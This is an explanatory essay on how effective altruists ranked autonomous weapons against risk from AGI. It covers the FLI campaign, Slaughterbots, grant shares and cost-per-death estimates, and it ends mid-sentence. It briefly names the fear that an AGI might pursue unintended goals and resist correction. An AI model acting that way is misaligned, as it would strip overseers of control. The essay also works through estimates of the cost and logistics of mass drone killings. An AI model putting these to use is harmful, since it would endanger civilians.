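# How Effective Altruists Ranked Autonomous Weapons Against the Risk from AGI

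## What is being compared, and how do effective altruists compare causes?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and working time do the most good. It took shape around 2010. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, helped set up the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. Donors in the movement fund malaria vaccine trials and campaigns on behalf of farm animals, and many of its members work on the dangers of artificial intelligence.

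Two of those dangers compete for the same donors and careers. One is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The other is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and that people might fail to control. Since about 2015, most effective altruists who work on AI have ranked AGI first and autonomous weapons well below it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit close to the movement, argued that the weapons deserved a higher priority.

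### Three weapons under one definition

States have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US definition covers any system that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full wording, which includes systems that a supervisor can override. The *Autonomous weapon* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses nearly the same wording. Diplomats in Geneva have been working from a similar text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), under which a weapon still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of the target in advance.

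The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that target selection distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that advises a human commander and from weapons that strike a target a human has already chosen. A missile that a pilot aims at one particular tank therefore falls outside the definition, however well it steers itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, so the American wording may change.

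Very different machines fit this description. A warship's automatic missile defence, such as the American Phalanx gun, tracks incoming missiles by radar and can fire before a sailor has time to decide. In its 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons of this kind to protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, but not to select human beings as targets. The main worry is that the computer will mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and the supervisor will notice too late.

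A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it. Many models don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. The Israeli Harpy does, because it homes in on radar transmitters by itself. Whoever launches such a weapon knows what kind of object it will hit, but may not know which one, or what will be next to it when it strikes. That raises concerns about the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and about the danger that a machine's strike will escalate a crisis between two states.

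A slaughterbot is a small, cheap, armed drone that finds and kills individual people by itself. The word comes from a 2017 short film by the Future of Life Institute. The worry is that a small group with enough drones might massacre a crowd, or hunt down everyone of one ethnicity or political party, because it would no longer need a soldier for every few victims. Better target recognition makes a missile defence safer but a slaughterbot more dangerous, so an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

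Military rules already reflect some of these differences. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts certain supervised defensive systems from senior review if they target equipment rather than people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the policy questions are "often very context dependent" because a submarine-hunting drone, a huge swarm and a robot dog with a gun differ in their risks and defensive value.

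### AGI and the risk to humanity's future

No comparable official text defines AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a slightly higher standard than matching most people's intellectual work. Some funders prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, because it specifies the effect but not the kind of machine that produces it. The fear is much the same under either term. A system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they did not intend and resist correction, or a few people might use it to take power permanently.

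Such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is broader and covers death or damage on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A war that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A risk factor does not itself cause a catastrophe but makes one more likely, as hostility between nuclear powers does. Autonomous weapons might matter as a direct means of mass killing or as a risk factor, and each claim needs its own evidence.

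How much worse one kind of catastrophe is than the other depends on whether one accepts longtermism. Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes it in *How to neglect the long term* as the view that, in at least some of today's most important decisions, the morally best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Critics hold that longtermism is plainly false, and many people who fear AGI do so because it could harm people already alive.

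### The organisations

Work on autonomous weapons centres on Geneva, where states discuss them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. Its expert group works by consensus (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*), so a few states can hold up the rest. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

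Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in 2013, campaigns for such a treaty. Its standard is meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand and direct each use of force. Governments can also take steps short of a treaty. Confidence-building measures, such as notification or shared testing standards, lower the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding. In Track II dialogues, experts from rival countries talk unofficially.

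The large funder on the effective-altruist side is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has been independent since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and has funded work on AI safety since 2015. 80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to work on in their careers. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity and researches where they should give it.

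The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes its mission as steering powerful technologies, such as AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, away from extreme, large-scale risks. Effective altruists share that concern, and the Institute shares people and donors with their movement. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and lists posts in which Aguirre and others argue for the Institute's causes and recruit staff. The Institute also once signed a public statement of the movement's guiding principles.

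Even so, the Future of Life Institute is a separate body. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* deny any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism, and its finances support this claim. Its endowment came from an unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts that gift at $665.8 million and also lists Founders Pledge among the donors. The two grants on the EA Forum's page total less than half of one percent of Buterin's gift. The Institute says that donors have no part in its decisions, except for Tallinn, who sits on its board. Its spending on films and treaty campaigns therefore does not count as the movement's.

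### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Effective altruists compare whole problems before they compare projects, which they call cause prioritization. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that a year's work on some problems helps far more people than a year's work on others, so the choice of problem may matter more than anything else in a career. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed the usual method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014.

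The method rests on three factors. Importance, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is how much of the problem more effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets. In the quantitative version each factor is a ratio, and the forum writer Arepo spells the ratios out in *Against neglectedness*, a critique from 2017. Multiplied together they give the quantity a donor wants to know:

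**good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)**

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because people can estimate the three pieces more easily than the whole. The last piece is one divided by current spending. If the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, one more dollar raises the total by a ten-millionth, and if it spends $10 billion, by a ten-billionth. This assumes diminishing returns. If each doubling of resources solves about the same further share of a problem, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already being spent.

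Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times more. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

| Factor | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0 points: solving the problem cuts extinction risk by 0.0000001% | 16 points: solving it cuts extinction risk by 10% |
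| Tractability | 0 points: doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem | 8 points: doubling the effort solves all of it |
| Neglectedness | 0 points: $100 billion a year already goes to it | 12 points: $100,000 a year or less |

Two invented problems show how the scoring works. Solving the first would cut the risk of extinction by 1% (14 points). It gets $10 million a year (8 points), and doubling that funding would solve 1% of the problem (4 points), for a total of 26. The second is a disease that causes the loss of 10 million years of healthy life each year (10 points). It gets $1 billion a year (4 points), and doubling that funding would solve a tenth of the problem (6 points), for a total of 20. The disease is ten times easier to make progress on, but the six-point gap means that an extra person does a thousand times more good by working on the extinction risk. If solving the first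 problem would cut extinction risk by only 0.001%, the two would tie.

A problem that could end humanity tends to rank highest because importance spans eight powers of ten on this scale and tractability only four, so a very large stake can outweigh poor prospects of success. The ranking also depends on how one weighs extinction against ordinary suffering. In 80,000 Hours' table, curing cancer is worth as much as a 0.1% cut in extinction risk. The organisation takes a longtermist view, but calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and invites readers with other values to substitute their own. Using its own assumptions, it scored risks from AI more than a thousand times higher than health in developing countries in 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

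*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* says that "very few people actually try to solve the equation", and Coefficient Giving says it relies more on qualitative comparison where it cannot measure the final goal, as with the chance of a global catastrophe. The three factors then serve as a checklist, and much of the result depends on judgements made before scoring starts.

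Several of those judgements directly affect how autonomous weapons are rated, including how broadly to define the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, and that a motivated person can change a score by redefining the problem. "Slaughterbots in the hands of terrorists" and "military uses of AI" would get different scores, and the problem will look bigger if it includes the weapons' effect on war between great powers as well as the people they kill.

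Another question is whose effort to count. The adviser usually scores only direct effort, by people who set out to solve the problem, and accounts for everyone else's under tractability. Scoring autonomous weapons this way requires deciding whether the work of a foreign ministry's arms-control desk, or an army's own safety testing, counts as direct. Neglect is also a reason to work on a problem only when others have neglected it for bad reasons. Arepo thinks the method gives neglectedness too much weight.

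The assumption of diminishing returns may fit treaty campaigns badly too. A campaign can spend money for years without results, then succeed suddenly when enough governments act. The method can handle this by treating a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to solving a tenth of it for certain, but someone still has to estimate that chance. 80,000 Hours usually finds tractability harder to score than the other two factors, since the scorer has to make predictions. For a treaty, that means guessing what the US and Russian governments will accept.

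## What did the Future of Life Institute do about autonomous weapons from 2015 to 2021?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute was raising research questions about autonomous weapons, and by July it was backing a ban. Over the next six years it hosted open letters, paid for a film and its sequel, and organised a pledge. Its main partners were the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. In the same years it gave out millions of dollars for AI safety research, but very little of that money went to work on weapons.

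### From research questions to a ban

The Institute began 2015 with a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which its co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for more research on making AI systems do what people want but did not mention weapons. The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and several people close to effective altruism, among them the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom.

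Weapons appeared only in the detailed research agenda, a paper of the same title (2016), as one topic under law and ethics. The paper left open whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to make a ban enforceable, and whether the weapons would cause accidental wars or become the favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. It mentioned a ban only as something other organisations had suggested.

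Russell and Walsh came out against an autonomous weapons arms race on 28 July, when they presented a second letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Tegmark, the Institute's president, wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Institute had "helped organize" the letter. The Institute also hosted the text and verified the signatures.

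The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, and the word "offensive" presumably excluded a warship's missile defence. Its main argument was that if one major military power developed such weapons, others would follow in an arms race. Because the weapons need no rare or expensive materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords who wanted to carry out ethnic cleansing through the black market. The letter also appealed to AI researchers' own interests, since killer robots might turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. It did not mention AGI or human extinction.

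According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 8,600 people signed the January letter, and more than 22,000 had signed this second one by the end of the year, including over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. The second letter can't have cost much, because the Institute spent only about 3% of its $2.9 million budget that year on outreach, or roughly $87,000, and most of that went on its news site. Unpaid directors and volunteers did most of the administration.

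In 2017 the Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. One of them, according to Digital Watch, was to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) reports that 1,273 AI researchers signed the principles. The arms-race principle was weaker than the 2015 letter's demand, because states could in theory avoid an arms race by agreeing on limits without a ban.

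### The founders' letter and *Slaughterbots*

In August 2017 company founders addressed a letter to the CCW, the UN forum in Geneva. Walsh did much of the organising, though people often credit the letter to the Future of Life Institute, which hosts it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* reports that he collected the signatures, and the text on the Institute's site gives his university address for companies that want to sign. The university's press release, which the Institute republished as *Killer robots* (2017), calls him "a key organiser".

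At first 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed, and within days the count reached 126 from 28 countries. They included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Before then, only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban.

The press release announced that the founders were urging the UN to ban the weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) does not contain the word "ban". It asked states to work hard at preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding destabilising effects, and it offered the companies' technical advice. A founder could therefore sign without supporting a total ban, although some signatories, such as Clearpath's Ryan Gariepy, did support one. The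 letter also complained that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of the convention's new expert group, due that week, because a few states had not paid their contributions.

Russell wanted to reach people who would never read an open letter. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Crowder (2017) that a very senior US defence official had assured him in a meeting that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was actually worried about the mass killing that becomes possible without human pilots, and he thought a film would make this clear.

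He wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a quite different script, and the Institute funded the film. *Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. In it, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a drone small enough to sit in his hand. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to stop it and carries an explosive charge, which it fires into the head of a mannequin. The film then shows assassinations and terrorist attacks with such drones. Experts disagreed about how realistic the scenario was.

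The film's release was timed for a diplomatic meeting in Geneva. Common Dreams (2017) reports that Russell and the Institute screened it there in November, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event, while the CCW's experts held their delayed first meeting. The Institute says that tens of millions of people saw the film within weeks and that it had passed 70 million views by 2021. Russell's interview and the Institute's announcements don't include the film's cost.

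Even so, Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50". He thought governments might first adopt something weaker, such as an informal moratorium or an agreement to notify each other of new weapons. An eventual treaty might ban only weapons that target people and still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat, because weapons there are less suited to mass killing.

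### The pledge and the sequel

In July 2018, at the same AI conference, now in Stockholm, the Institute asked companies and researchers to make a commitment of their own, after its earlier letters had asked governments to act. Those who signed its pledge promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer 2018) reports their reason, which was that there were no international rules at the time. They also called on governments to adopt such rules.

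This time the Institute organised the pledge, with Walsh again closely involved. Conn (2018) reports in *About the LAWS Pledge* that more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. Google DeepMind signed as a company. The pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons, so a company could sign it and still build missile defences.

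The Institute released the sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's five-yearly review conference. In it, any group that wants to massacre a particular kind of person can get the weapons. The Institute now had a more specific demand, which it took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) called for a new treaty with binding rules, including a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. This was close to the partial ban Russell had thought possible in 2017.

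The sequel was also more closely tied to established campaigns. *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) directed viewers to an Amnesty International petition and announced a panel with speakers from the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Institute did not publish a cost for this film either. By then more than 250 organisations had signed the 2018 pledge.

### One grant in 37

The Institute's research grants had a different purpose from its work on autonomous weapons, and were funded mostly by Musk. In January 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, he gave the Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Most of this was for technical work, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised. The first round could use up to $6 million of his gift. Nearly 300 teams applied, and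 the funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise miss out, as it explains in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

On 1 July 2015, four weeks before the weapons letter, the Institute announced 37 award winners. It put the total at about $7 million at the time and at $6.5 million in later accounts, while the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6,704,830. Only one award was explicitly about weapons. It went to Heather Roff, a political scientist then at the University of Denver, who worked with the British disarmament group Article 36.

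| Recipient | Subject | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Giving AI systems human values | $342,727 | 5.1% |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 | 3.7% |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Meaningful human control of weapons | $136,918 | 2.0% |

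Roff's award was close to the average for the 36 grants other than Bostrom's. Russell, the scientist behind the weapons letter and the film, received two and a half times as much for research on AI in general. Two other grants have titles that might suggest weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Peter Asaro's grant, on regulating autonomous agents, was about who is liable when systems such as self-driving cars and shopping assistants cause harm. Wendell Wallach's was about the development of autonomous machines generally. Counting both in full would raise the share for weapons to only 6.5%.

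Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and governments and campaigners had taken it up without agreeing on what it required. Roff's project was meant to define it precisely. Kumar (2016) describes two main results in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*.

The first was a database of 284 weapon systems. Diplomats at the CCW kept returning to the same two or three examples, such as the Israeli Harpy, and the ICRC had asked for more information about what armies already used. Roff collected public data on deployed systems from leading manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, and recorded which of about 20 capabilities each weapon had. She grouped these capabilities into three indices: whether a weapon can move by itself, whether it can identify targets, and whether it can set goals, plan and communicate. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first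 two, but few if any had the capabilities in the third. In her data, the newest developments were mainly in communications and target identification, and less in hardware.

The second result was *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a paper Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. It proposed that control is meaningful only if the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, the user has accurate information, and a person can intervene in time. Roff thought the usual military assurance that a human would always be "in the loop" was unhelpful, because people will always decide to use these weapons at some level. Her test was whether a commander could still take the precautions that the law requires in each attack. The paper was useful to the Institute's own campaign, because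 its July 2015 letter had demanded meaningful human control without defining it.

Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the round's six policy and strategy projects. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it judged that it would probably not have funded them directly, though it had not studied them in depth. It did not name the six, so it is unclear whether Roff's was among them.

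### Large audience, small budget

The weapons campaign was probably the Institute's most visible work in these years. The campaign's letter had more than twice as many signatures as the one on AI safety research, and the film reached people whom research grants could not. People who knew the Institute only from the news might have thought it was a disarmament group.

By contrast, research grants for AI safety made up 89% of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 budget. In January 2018, two months after *Slaughterbots*, Kumar announced a second grant competition in *December, 2017 Newsletter* (2018) and wrote that AI safety "lies at the core of FLI's mission". That competition awarded $2 million to ten projects on the safety of AGI, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Roff's grant was about 1.6% of the money awarded over the two rounds.

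The cost of the films is missing, but the Institute would have had to spend more than $8 million on advocacy to match the two grant rounds. That is hard to believe for an eight-minute film, some web pages and a largely volunteer staff. According to InfluenceWatch, the Institute's total expenses for all its causes were $468,809 in 2020. They rose to $16.1 million in 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, so the sequel was the only part of the campaign made when the Institute had a lot of money.

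Some effective-altruist money may have helped pay for the advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave the Institute $626,000 in general support from 2017 to 2020, which an organisation can normally spend on any of its work. If the Institute spent some of it on the advocacy, that was its own choice and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy wanted a campaign against autonomous weapons.

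## Could autonomous weapons kill on the scale of a global catastrophe?

By 2020 the Future of Life Institute had the impression that many effective altruists thought its campaign on autonomous weapons was unimportant. In November of that year its co-founder Anthony Aguirre answered them on the EA Forum with *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). One of his three arguments, that governing the weapons would set a precedent for governing AGI, does not depend on how many people they kill. The other two, which do, are that some autonomous weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb and that an arms race in them would make nuclear war more likely.

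### The price of 100,000 deaths

Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction by how few people it takes to use one. Deaths from guns, tanks and aircraft rise roughly in line with the number of people using them, so a very large massacre needs something like an army. A nuclear bomb lets one person's decision destroy a city. Slaughterbots would also let one person kill on that scale, because nobody has to steer each drone. He was less worried about weapons that attack vehicles or bases, since their targets are more likely to be military, and he did not want to ban automatic missile defences.

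His estimate starts from the parts. A slaughterbot is roughly a small drone, a bullet and the electronics of a smartphone, and he thought mass production could bring the price down to $100. If half of the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $400. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. In general:

**cost per death = price of a drone × allowance for delivery ÷ share of drones that succeed**

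For comparison, Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on central San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. He puts the cost of a nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a development programme costing billions. The drones would therefore be about as cheap per death and far cheaper to develop. He also thinks they could fit in a 40-foot shipping container, which would be safe to transport and hard to detect. This is plausible but tight, because such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, roughly a drinks can's volume for each of the 200,000 drones.

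He expected the threat to grow, because drones and their software keep improving while nuclear bombs have changed much less. Governments might also use drones more readily than nuclear bombs, since a drone can pick out a uniform, a face or an ethnic group, and it leaves buildings standing and the land habitable. A responsible commander could use that precision to spare children and the wounded, but someone else could use it to kill one part of a population, perhaps with fewer qualms than about using a bomb that kills everyone.

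### Range, shelter and chicken wire

Kyle Bogosian, who had defended AI weapons on the same forum in 2017, commented on the post passage by passage. He wrote that nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public three years after the film, which suggested that they were harder to make or less useful than the Institute believed.

His main objection was the drones' short range. Micro-drones that cost $100 could fly only about 100 metres. From one container they could reach about three hectares, which would hold 100,000 victims only if the crowd were tightly packed. Consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars, and a slaughterbot also has to carry a weapon and a computer. Several containers would cover more ground, but the attackers would have to coordinate them, perhaps while someone was jamming their radios.

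A drone flying at 20 kilometres an hour would also need half an hour to travel ten kilometres. The first explosions would warn everyone else, and the alarm would spread by phone. Most people in a city are inside a building or vehicle at any moment, and they would have to stay there only until the drones' batteries ran out, probably within minutes. If such attacks became a familiar danger, cities could put light roofs over pavements and install devices that shoot drones down. Bogosian also thought that hundreds of thousands of killing machines were beyond the means of any terrorist group, and he did not believe that an army would build them and then lose them to such a group.

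These objections change two numbers in Aguirre's calculation. Drones with a longer range cost more, and shelter and defences lower the share that succeed. The table varies both numbers and leaves his allowance for delivery unchanged.

| Price of a drone | Share that succeed | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 1 in 2 | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
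| $1,000 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 1 in 20 | 2 million | $40,000 | $4 billion |

A large military could afford even the last row. But two million drones are much harder to hide and deliver than one container.

Consumer drones have since overcome part of the distance problem. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes a 2025 camera drone, the DJI Mavic 4 Pro, that flies for 51 minutes, reaches 54 miles an hour and can be controlled from more than 20 miles away. At top speed it would cover Bogosian's ten kilometres in about seven minutes. But even without a weapon it costs just under $2,500, nearly 25 times as much as Aguirre's drone.

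Aguirre replied that Bogosian had allowed for better defences but not for better attackers, and had assumed that governments could protect every soft target. Even if they could, he argued, having these weapons in the world would bring great expense and fear. He pointed to Turkey's Kargu drone as evidence that armies found such weapons useful. He agreed that, for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, smaller states that make or buy the weapons were a far greater danger than terrorists. But he still expected some of the weapons to leak, as weapons had from Syria to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Bogosian answered that anyone who assumes attackers will improve should assume defenders will too.

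Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, had raised similar doubts in December 2017, a month after the film came out. In an excerpt published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the core of his article. Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He rejected the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

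Aguirre, Tegmark, Russell and a colleague replied in January 2018. Their central claim, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a few people could launch almost unlimited numbers of weapons that need no individual supervision. They added that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in mass production.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) did not dispute that terrorists would get armed drones. He thought hobby drones were already too common for anyone to stop people turning them into crude autonomous weapons. He cited two recent attacks, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but doubted that groups outside government would ever reach the scale of mass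 destruction. Since Aguirre later agreed that states were the greater danger, the film's terrorists are the weakest part of the Institute's case. A government is a more plausible attacker because it has the factories, though it usually has other ways to kill.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone in the Ukraine war at around $1,000 and compares it with Aguirre's estimate of $400. Aguirre made his estimate 15 months before the full-scale invasion, and it was too low by a factor of only two and a half.

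At $1,000 each, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 million, which even a fairly poor state could afford. But a battlefield cost does not show that anyone could kill that many civilians at once. Most drones in Ukraine need a pilot to steer them, a crew to launch them from near the front, scouts to find targets, and an army to supply them. Aguirre's argument depends on weapons that work without those people. The $1,000 figure also comes from killing soldiers a few at a time over a long war. A mass attack would have to get a huge number of drones into a city before people took shelter, and nobody has tried that.

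The battlefield figure could also be too high. Soldiers at the front watch the sky and have trenches, jammers, nets and guns. Civilians in an unprepared city have none of these defenses, so a first attack there might cost less per death than attacks on soldiers in Ukraine, though later attacks would probably cost more.

Drones are becoming more autonomous. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian model that locks on to a soldier's face before it fires. It also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, resolved as "no". A toll of 100,000 deaths would be 2,000 times the newer question's threshold of 50.

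### From a massacre to a global catastrophe

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, across several regions, within a few years at most. An older definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković excludes a disaster that kills 10,000 people and includes one that kills ten million. The drones in Aguirre's container would kill a tenth as many people as the one-million threshold requires. On his figures, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, and ten million deaths would take 20 million drones and $4 billion.

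Maas and his co-authors compared the $40 million with the price of nuclear weapons. An American Minuteman III missile costs about $48.5 million with three warheads, and a B61 bomb costs $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft. If each of the missile's warheads killed 100,000 people, each death would cost about $160. They judged that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The advantage of drones is that building them takes no uranium or plutonium.

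They also doubted that anyone could get enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, compared with sales of about five million consumer drones in 2020. The war has made that forecast obsolete, because Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year. Supply no longer looks like the main obstacle for a state at war, though delivering the drones to several regions of the world still does.

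Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near term, although swarms might one day match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They thought a terrorist group would struggle to prepare a global attack unnoticed. They saw a need for more research on drones that carry chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on governments that use drones for repression or genocide at home. Much of Bogosian's reply is weaker when applied to genocide, because a government that controls the territory doesn't need surprise or long range and can search buildings for months.

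Human extinction would be much harder. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), calculated that killing ten billion people with $30 drones, one per person, would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery. He assumed that a superpower might spend up to $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price of a drone would have to fall to $10, and perhaps below $1. The drones would also need a range of about 1,000 kilometres, defences would have to lag behind, and states would have to stockpile swarms that could kill civilians. All this would have to happen before AGI arrived, which looks less likely now than it did in 2018. Turchin put the chance of extinction by this route at about 1%, a rough judgement that he did not derive from his model. He thought drones were much more likely to add to the destruction of a world war.

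### A small change in the chance of nuclear war

In the comments under his post, Aguirre gave his intuition that, at least in the medium term, autonomous weapons would risk a global catastrophe mainly by setting off a nuclear war, unless they could reproduce themselves. Of the ways they could destabilise the world, accidental war worried him most.

He explained that an army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but that an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour once autonomous weapons fight each other. Each side then has a reason to make its machines faster and harder to predict, until they react to each other before any human can step in. He also expected governments to use force more readily when they risk no soldiers and the victim can't easily tell who attacked.

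He then compared the lives at stake. Suppose a war kills N soldiers and has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves N lives but changes the probability to Py. The expected deaths are:

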